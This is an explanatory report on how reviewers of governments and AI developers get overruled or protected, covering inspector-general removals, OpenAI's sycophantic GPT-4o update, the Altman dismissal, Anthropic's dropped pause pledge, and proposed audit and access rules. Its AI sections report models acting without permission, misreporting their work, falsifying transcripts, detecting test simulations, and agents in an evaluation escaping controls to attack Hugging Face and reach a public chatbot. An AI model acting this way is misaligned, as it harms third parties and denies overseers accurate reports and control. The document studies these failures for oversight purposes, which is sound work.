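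CAISI kept testing models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found that agents built on one of DeepSeek's models were far more likely to obey malicious instructions than agents built on American models. The same month, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had then fixed them.

The work on ChatGPT Agent is a better sign of independence than work on a Chinese model, because an American agency has little reason to go easy on a Chinese competitor. But helping American companies against foreign regulators is an odd task for a reviewer, because a report that an American model is dangerous would give those regulators a reason to act.

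CAISI's 2025 mandate gave it no power to demand a model, compel a company to report a test or delay a release. The federal government still relied on companies' consent in September 2026, when six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. CAISI can find faults in the models that companies agree to submit, but it cannot replace a reporting requirement.

### Should a president control his reviewers?

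The case for presidential control is that voters elect the president but not inspectors general, who can send armed investigators to someone's home. If no elected official could remove an inspector general who abused this power, voters would have no way to correct the abuse. Texas Standard reports that Chief Justice John Roberts made this argument in *Slaughter*, writing that only officials the president can remove "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people".

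Soskin accepts this argument, although it led to his own removal. He thinks a direct line to the president gives an inspector general the standing to refuse a cabinet secretary's demands. He also recalls that inspectors general met hours before the removals to discuss Trump's orders on office attendance and diversity programmes. Most planned to carry out the orders in their own way, separately from their departments. This is weak evidence of defiance, since they meant to comply and report to the White House. But reviewers can have aims of their own, and removal for cause does little to stop one who follows every rule but pursues trivial faults and ignores large ones.

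Another argument against presidential control is that voters can only judge a president on what they know. He runs the departments that inspectors general examine, so he often has the most to lose from an honest report. If he can dismiss inspectors general without explanation, he controls part of the evidence voters use to judge him. Those who stay may then avoid sensitive subjects, and the public won't learn what they would have reported. Elections are also a weak check on a second-term president, who cannot run again.

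The argument for presidential control is strong when an official can make arrests or issue subpoenas, and much weaker when the official only reports findings to Congress. Congress could leave criminal investigations under the president and give audits to a more protected office.

Neither argument justifies withholding the reasons. The 2022 law let Trump remove every inspector general as long as he waited 30 days and gave his reasons, which would have helped voters judge whether he was right.

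Trump's decision to revoke Biden's AI order is easier to defend on democratic grounds than his removal of the inspectors general. A new president is entitled to change a predecessor's policy, and the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, so voters could have known what to expect. But Trump should have explained what would replace the red-team reports.

### Which safeguards survive

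A notice period delays a removal by 30 days only if the president obeys it. Trump did not, and the inspectors general left the same day. The rule still exposed the override because it gave a judge a clear standard to apply. It would work better if Congress made a removal ineffective until the notice period ended, although the administration would probably argue that *Slaughter* forbids this.

Fixed terms gave even less protection. LeBlanc had more than two years left in his, and the appeals court found that the statute covering his position did not limit removal. A fixed term can keep an official in office only if a new president is willing to leave them there.

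Until June 2026, the strongest protection was a rule that officials could be removed only for cause, and it may still work for officials with little executive power. But a court ruling can come too late to return an official to the job. Comey won her case 15 months after her dismissal, when she had already taken another job, and the judge reinstated her only on paper, with back pay up to the date she accepted that job.

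The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead require a quorum, or votes from members of both parties, before an agency can act. This can restrain a regulator that a president wants to use. It protects a reviewing body poorly, because a president who wants fewer critical reports can dismiss enough members to leave it without a quorum.

A duty to report to the legislature can pass to a successor when an official is removed. But it doesn't ensure that the successor is thorough, and it depends on legislators being willing to act. Senators from both parties asked Trump for his reasons for the removals, and the Senate then confirmed a replacement without getting them.

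An AI reporting duty set by statute would have survived the revocation of Biden's order, because only Congress could have repealed it. But the government would still have had to enforce it, and a statute achieves little when the president ignores it and the courts have no useful remedy, as happened with the Inspector General Act.

A reviewer is probably safest outside the executive branch. The head of GAO serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. But the Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. So GAO can tell Congress how well CAISI does its job, but Congress could not give GAO the power to enforce rules on AI developers.

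GAO also depends on Congress for money. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting its budget by about half, though the final budget kept its funding roughly level. The president still appoints its head from candidates that a commission of congressional leaders recommends.

Being in the legislative branch does not always protect an office from the president. In May 2025 the White House dismissed Shira Perlmutter, head of the US Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress. A day earlier, her office had released a draft report that questioned some AI companies' use of copyrighted work, though the timing does not prove that the report was the reason. She challenged the dismissal, and after the Cook ruling the administration asked the appeals court to let it remove her while the case continued, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.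 Her office also registers copyrights, which lets the administration argue that she exercises executive power. GAO is better protected partly because it has so little executive power.

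## AI companies that overruled or heeded their own testers

The public usually finds out when a president removes a reviewer, but company managers can override their own testers in private, and outsiders may hear about it only if something goes wrong. OpenAI's 2025 update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is unusually well documented because it went wrong within days and the company explained its decision.

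### The update that "felt" slightly off

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it said the idea had potential.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before a release. Automated tests covered maths, coding and personality, among other things. Safety tests checked mainly for harm that a malicious user could do, and a bad result could block the launch. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company called a "vibe check". Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on another version.

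The update generally did well on the automated tests, and the trial users liked it. But no pre-release test specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

Only the vibe check raised doubts. According to OpenAI, some testers disliked the change in tone or thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none flagged sycophancy. But employees told The New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because managers can dismiss vague unease more easily than a named fault.

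OpenAI's managers had to decide whether a few subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good scores. They released it because trial users had liked it. Four employees told the Times that users were also more likely to return to this version daily, which the product team treated as an important measure of success.

This did not answer the testers' objection. People enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model should do well in a test of what users like. OpenAI later concluded that it had made a similar mistake in training, where rewarding the model partly for users' thumbs-up ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting the scores override the vibe checks. The managers did consider the testers' warning, which was vague, but they had no evidence that it was wrong.

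By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the updated model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. But the previous version was sycophantic too, as Altman acknowledged in saying that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

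The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The update lasted four days, so it can't explain most of these cases, but they suggest the testers were worried about something more serious than tone.

OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability and personality could block a launch, even if testers' judgement was the only evidence and the user figures looked good. It also added sycophancy tests. Under these rules the testers could have stopped the April update. But OpenAI did not say how strong their objections had to be, and the commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that a newer, safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

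### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

The testers could only advise, but OpenAI's board had formal power over management and still could not sustain its decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a commercial company. On 17 November, four of the board's six members dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving almost no details.

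Investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered jobs to him and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the employees' letter. Within five days Altman had his job back, and only one of those four directors remained on the board.

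The participants still disagree about the reasons. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly misinformed the board, including about the company's safety processes. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, later described one example, in which Altman told directors an internal safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Toner found it had approved only one. Toner also said that employees had supported Altman partly because they feared retaliation or believed the company would collapse without him.

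The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety. It found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't weigh these findings against Toner's account.

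The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman shows why formal authority may not be enough, although it was not a response to a failed safety test. The board could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his replacement. It also gave employees too little information to judge whether he deserved to be dismissed, which made it much easier for his supporters to win them over.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

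A company can avoid breaking an inconvenient rule by changing it first. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It dropped this promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now expects to delay development over catastrophic risks only if it also has a significant lead over its competitors.

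Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping while rivals raced ahead would not help anyone. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had not followed its example by making their own rules. It replaced the pledge with promises of regular risk reports, published safety goals and outside review of some reports.

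Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, which is when a rival is close behind. The new condition exempts Anthropic then. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic is right that a pause by one company might achieve little, which is a reason not to promise one. But this doesn't justify dropping the threshold, because Anthropic could have kept the old test and announced whenever a model failed it, even if the company then carried on.

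After the change, a worried employee could no longer point to a rule that required Anthropic to stop, though the company could still pause voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026 Anthropic was insisting its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. By the end of the month, it had disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

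OpenAI had weakened its rules in April 2025, shortly before the GPT-4o update. It dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had extra training in dangerous subjects, and said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, was pleased overall that OpenAI had updated its policy but accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Anthropic, by contrast, explained its change publicly.

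### When testing prevailed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI accepted delays of a kind it had refused for GPT-4o. Its tests could not rule out that an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

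OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company used the time to isolate its training systems better and improve monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August. OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that could block a model even from internal use.

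OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run bypassed the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. The company resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

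A different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due for release in October. In internal tests it sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off, because the model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on difficult tasks. Customers would presumably have valued that, so OpenAI gave up a useful improvement by withholding the model.

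Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that no private company should be making such decisions. Some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic, and a less cautious competitor could take advantage of the next delay. A commenter replied that only the company that made a model can decide not to release it. That is true in practice, but a government could require companies to get its approval before a release.

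Heeding the tests also protects the public only if the tests are good. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date before releasing it. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute then found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use. Even so, OpenAI could have followed its own test results and still missed Astra's tendency to carry out these attacks.

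### Why did the testers win in 2026?

The fault in GPT-6.1 Astra looked more serious than the one in GPT-4o. Agents that exceeded their instructions had just broken into another company, whereas in April 2025 OpenAI's managers had heard that a chatbot sounded odd. The testers of GPT-6.1 Astra also had poor results on alignment tests to support them. The public therefore still doesn't know whether OpenAI would keep the promise it made after the GPT-4o update, to block a model on testers' judgement alone.

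Publicity probably mattered too. By late September reporters were following every incident at OpenAI, and another one soon after a release would have been very damaging. In April 2025, by contrast, the company expected the update to be subtle and didn't plan to announce it. But publicity can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September despite the same scrutiny.

Jain explained why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but did not say who had decided, or whether anyone had argued for releasing it. OpenAI wrote of the GPT-4o update only that "we decided to launch the model". Without knowing who decided, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had given its testers more power or the same managers had become more worried.

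OpenAI's next release, on 17 November, was GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, according to which both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". One of the two reasons OpenAI gave for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was that it communicated poorly about its work. The problem may be milder in the new models, but outsiders can't tell without comparable scores for GPT-6.1 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

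These cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Outsiders usually learn that managers overruled testers only when the product fails in public, whereas a company has good reason to announce that it listened. Outsiders cannot count the warnings that managers ignored without visible harm, or the faults that testers privately persuaded them to fix.

### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was an original member, so he was reviewing some of his own decisions. That September he left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee also gained the power to delay a release over safety concerns.

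The safety committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can require safety measures, up to halting a release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made that power one of their conditions for not opposing OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. On safety matters, directors must consider OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, may not sit on the company's own board but can attend its meetings as an observer.

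This is a stronger safeguard than a company's promise, because OpenAI cannot simply drop commitments it made to the attorneys general. It also requires less of directors than dismissing a popular chief executive. Employees who would follow Altman out if he were fired might well accept a month's delay.

But the committee relies heavily on management and staff to tell it about a problem. It had the power to delay a release in April 2025, but OpenAI never mentions the committee in its account of the GPT-4o update. The company regarded the update as minor, so the testers' doubts may never have reached the committee. Most of its members in 2025 also sat on the company's board, which made the committee less independent than Kolter's position suggests. Stopping a release also does not reduce the danger from a model still in testing, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face.

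The public can't judge how the committee uses its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release. The Safety Advisory Group, a lower committee made up of employees, judges which safeguards a model needs. Obsolete found that OpenAI's 2025 policy did not name the group's members. OpenAI could publish each committee's decisions after a model's release, with trade secrets removed.

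### Reasons, dissent and whistleblowers

Managers could also be required to write down their reasons before overruling a finding. If OpenAI's managers had written in April 2025 that they were dismissing complaints about the model's tone because users liked it, someone might have noticed that users would like flattery too. But managers can write reasons to suit a decision they have already made, and if the document stays secret, its only readers may be colleagues who depend on those managers.

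Publishing the testers' objections alongside a release would let customers and regulators judge the decision. OpenAI partly does this when it reports bad test results, as it did for GPT-6.2, but test results don't show what the testers recommended or whether managers overruled them. Testers may also write more cautiously if they expect the public to read it, so a company could instead publish a summary of the disagreement without names. A company could still disclose a problem and release the model anyway, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2.

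Whistleblower protection helps when managers won't disclose a finding. A California law in force since January 2026 bars large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law is mainly about catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It would probably do little to protect a tester who thought a chatbot was flattering vulnerable users.

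Protection is also more useful before a dismissal than after it. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had already lost their jobs when they addressed their open letter to the board and the company's safety committees, among others, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. An employee with a similar worry would be safer if the Safety and Security Committee could hear complaints directly and had to approve the dismissal of anyone who had made one.

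## Rules proposed for AI auditors and evaluators

OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but it learns about problems from the company it oversees. Several new rules would also let outsiders examine AI developers. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California followed in September with a voluntary scheme. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, already included terms for outside testing.

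### What the rules require

The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July. Its annual audit requirement goes well beyond the earlier laws of California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Those laws mostly let developers assess and report their own risks.

The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Biden's revoked order used the same threshold. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to hire an auditor. They must also publish a safety framework and update it every year. The framework has to address topics including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its own models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

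FMG's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it, says that the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework. This could expose a company that breaks its commitments. For instance, an auditor with OpenAI's records could have checked Helen Toner's claim that Sam Altman misled directors about safety approvals.

But the developer writes the framework, so it largely sets the standard for its own audit. An auditor who checked Anthropic against its new policy the day after it dropped its pledge to pause would have found nothing wrong. A vague promise to test for biological risks "where appropriate" would also be hard to break. The developer also hires the auditor, so the Act leaves room for capture as well as formalism.

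California's governor signed two bills on 9 September. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set requirements for "independent verification organisations", which would assess AI models. In a California Senate press release, the bill's author calls the framework voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

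Both California laws regulate auditors more than developers. They may keep out firms that know nothing about AI, which would help anyone choosing an auditor for Illinois. But a developer that expects a bad result can stay out of a voluntary scheme, and one that takes part can still look for the most lenient firm on the list.

Companies that sign the EU code commit to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". According to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), this includes, where appropriate, access to a model's internal workings and to versions without safeguards. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is no riskier than a comparable one that has already gone through assessment, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is fair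 while there are so few evaluators, but companies have little reason to search very hard.

The remaining proposals have less force. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, proposes audit requirements for frontier AI companies, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, sets minimum operating conditions, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. The evaluators' public letter, which calls for protection from retaliation, is only a request.

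These rules help little if the authorities never hear about an incident. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting in California. The state's law covers "critical safety incidents", defined narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation when they broke out. Developers deliberately test dangerous abilities in evaluations, sometimes with the safeguards off, so exempting evaluations is unwise.

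### Levels of assurance

The most detailed plan for audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It has nearly 50 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more work if companies adopted the plan. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine the whole company, not just one model. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

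Honest audits can deserve very different amounts of trust, so the plan grades them on four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less for granted and examines more of the company. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it in any way that matters.

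Suppose a company claims that it monitors everything its AI agents do. In a low-level audit, the auditor might read the company's description of the monitor and test the monitor on one system. In a more demanding audit, the auditor would look for agents that the monitor does not cover and ask staff what happens when it raises an alarm. At the top level, the auditor would also have to establish that the company had not prepared a special set of logs for the audit.

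Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers. They describe it as the peak of current practice, so adopting this baseline would make the best existing arrangements routine. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models. It requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company more broadly. They say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

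This admission means that every AI audit today partly depends on the company's honesty. Publishing the level would at least let readers see how much, and it would help with Jacob Krell's complaint that clients treat a partial audit as assurance about a whole system. But even AAL-4 is defined in terms of deception by the company, and in the Hugging Face case the agents themselves falsified their transcripts. An auditor would have to rule out deception by the agents too.

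To guard against formalism, the plan would have auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of confirming the ones the company picked. Each finding would also state its assumptions and expire when they stopped holding. If an auditor approved a model's safeguards in January and the company replaced them in March, nobody could keep citing the January result.

The plan does less to prevent override. The company's board and executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases, while the public might see a redacted version. This makes it harder for one manager to hide a finding, but does not oblige anyone to act on it. The plan also calls for governments to require audits when they buy AI systems. A company might then fix a problem to keep a contract, but only if the buyer reads the findings instead of just checking that an audit took place.

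The table compares this plan with the three sets of rules that have the clearest terms. A dash means the comparison leaves the term out, though the rule may still cover it.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU code of practice | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who picks and pays the reviewer** | The developer hires the auditor | Taking part is voluntary; the state sets standards for auditors | The company looks for a qualified evaluator | Standard terms to stop companies shopping for lenient auditors; new ways to pay |
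| **Access owed** | — | — | "Appropriate" access, usually for at least 20 business days | Model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews, depending on the level |
| **What the test must cover** | Compliance, including with the developer's own framework | Risks from AI systems and models | Serious risks from the most capable models | Four kinds of risk across the whole company |
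| **Who sees the result** | — | — | — | Full report for the board and executives, and some regulators; a summary or redacted version for others |
| **What must follow** | — | — | — | Findings expire when their assumptions fail; no general duty to fix faults |

### What counts as enough access

A company and an evaluator can easily disagree about what "appropriate" means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the term more precise. It separates what an evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells the evaluator and how long the work can last, and combines the first two into three access levels.

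At AL1, or "black-box" access, the evaluator sends the model prompts and reads the answers, and the company provides only basic information. The company may also let the evaluator read the chain of thought or test a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

AL2, or "grey-box" access, adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each word it wrote. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), and the company explains how it ran its own tests. At AL3, or "white-box" access, the evaluator can inspect and change the internals and read the company's full test reports.

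These differences matter because a model can give a safe answer for more than one reason. A model that doesn't explain how to make a toxin may lack the information, or may have it but be trained to refuse. A tester who sees only the refusal may not be able to tell which, but one who can fine-tune the model can try to undo the refusal training and check whether it can then give the instructions.

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update and AL2 a significant jump in ability. They suggest AL3 for a dramatic jump, or when the release decision depends on the result. They also match AL1 to the EU code's phrase "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative". If they are right, a company could satisfy the code with the weakest level. But the code doesn't state this, and a regulator could reasonably ask for more.

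The time an evaluation needs is easier to define. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have and find obvious faults, but they can seldom design a new test or repeat one that broke. During a longer period, however, the company may change the model before releasing it, and the evaluator would then need a few more days with the final version.

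### Deeper access and secrecy

Companies often refuse deeper access for fear of theft or leaks. In a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, Hurel and colleagues rated how far each kind of access could help someone steal, copy, sabotage or misuse a model. They drew on three workshops and consulted 39 experts, with support from Google.

Access that allows changes to a model's internals ranked as the riskiest kind, because an intruder could remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. Read-only access to the internals carries a high risk of theft. Sending prompts ranked among the safest kinds of access, but a competitor can collect enough answers to train an imitation, so even AL1 carries some risk.

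These ratings are informed guesses. The report calls them indicative, says that some of the threats are hypothetical, and takes most of its examples from incidents that did not involve evaluators. The closest example is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model ended up on a public file-sharing network. But Meta had let the files leave its control, whereas an evaluator can do much grey-box and white-box work through the company's servers, or on its premises, without holding a copy.

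RUSI's list of precautions weakens companies' argument that deeper access is too dangerous, because the companies could often reduce that danger themselves. The list includes logins that expire automatically, session logs, security screening of evaluators and sealed environments that nobody can export files from. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical controls.

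Companies would review the pattern of an evaluator's queries to catch theft, but this could spoil the test by revealing what the evaluator is looking for. The guards at Y-12 had a similar advantage after seeing the attack plans. A company could assign the review to security staff kept separate from the people who train the model, and the evaluator could ask for a list of everyone who saw the queries.

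### Can data replace access?

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor with less access to a model could compensate with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the model each probe could access, its number of queries and its size, and ran each combination 64 times.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap. If a model approves 50 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another, the gap is 0.10. The researchers built 1,650 small models with different gaps and gave the probes between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. Among reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing more of the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because the gap is calculated from the model's answers. An auditor doing the kind of bias audit that New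 York's Local Law 144 requires probably needs good data far more than access to the software's internals.

In the second task, a dishonest developer swapped answers. For example, a model might reject a loan applicant, and the company might report the answer it gave for a very similar applicant whom it accepted. The researchers built 1,500 models and scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the final yes or no stayed at about 0.5, however large they were and however many queries they had. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added a further 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, which brought the result to only about 0.7.

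The third task used four large language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters each. The probes had to spot when a model told to deceive gave a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise get right. They scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the internals, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Further layers added almost nothing on average. Mistral was an exception. Its probes kept improving with deeper layers, and extra data could make up for missing layers.

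These scores depended on training the probes on the same kind of lie they were tested on. On other kinds, the average score for probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Extra training data often made the drop worse, perhaps because the probes became fitted to features specific to one kind of lie. The 0.67 average is probably the better guide to a real audit, because the auditor can't get a labelled set of the lies a new model will tell.

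Goyal and colleagues hope that companies and auditors can use such results to negotiate access. A company that won't reveal its model's internals could offer more queries instead. This could work well for a fairness audit, but queries alone were useless in the second task, where the company was cheating. A regulator should therefore be wary of accepting this trade from a company it does not trust. The three tasks are also far simpler than finding out whether an AI agent will attack another company's servers, so auditors can infer little from the results about how much access that would take.

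### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

More access and data don't help if the reviewer overlooks the same things as the system it is reviewing. This is a growing problem because auditors now use AI models to read evidence. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run some of the attacking agents.

Suppose a developer's check misses a fault with probability p, and an auditor's check misses it with probability q. If the misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is pq. If the two checks tend to miss the same faults, the chance is

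pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

Here r is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated. The square root combines how much each check's result varies from fault to fault. Multiplying it by r gives the extra chance that the checks miss the same fault.

If each check misses 10 per cent of faults, p and q are both 0.1 and the square root is 0.09. When r = 0, both checks miss the same 1 per cent of faults. When r = 0.5, they both miss 1 per cent plus half of 9 per cent, which is 5.5 per cent. When r = 1, they both miss the same 10 per cent, so the auditor catches no faults that the other check misses.

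In a batch of 1,000 faults, the developer would miss 100. Of two auditors that perform equally well when tested alone, one whose blind spots are unrelated to the developer's would catch 90 of those 100, while one whose blind spots have a correlation of 0.5 with the developer's would catch only 45.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, reach the same result for two equally reliable reviewers. They also show that adding reviewers soon stops helping. If the correlation between reviewers is 0.5, an unlimited number of them is worth no more than two independent ones.

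Buying models from different companies reduces the correlation less than one might hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. Those judges were scoring text, so the figure may not apply to auditors.

People share blind spots too. In an older software experiment, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification, and the versions failed together far more often than would be expected by chance. Two human auditors who trained at the same AI company could likewise miss the same problems. A simple program that anyone can rerun avoids some of this risk, but only for questions as simple as how many messages the agents sent.

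Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading every audit from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system under review, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade. An audit could get a 0 even if a regulator appointed the auditor, if the auditor used the company's own model to read logs that the company's agent had written about itself.

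By one calculation, an internal team using a model from the same family would report 5.9 per cent of the missed faults it could in principle detect, while an outside firm with different technology and tamper-evident records would report between 77 and 90 per cent. The inputs are assumed, not measured, so the figures only illustrate the argument. The rule of taking the lowest grade is more useful, because it stops a company from advertising an independent auditor while saying nothing about the evidence.

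They also want each important record to include a statement of what it leaves out, because a genuine log can still cover only a tenth of what happened. For example, the investigators had to work out for themselves how much was missing from the first transcripts that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood.

### Independence when there are few experts

Strict independence rules would exclude many of the people who can audit AI companies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and people to observe a waiting period when moving between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. But someone who has never worked with an AI company may not know where to look for problems. Even METR is small, and in late 2026 it was already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

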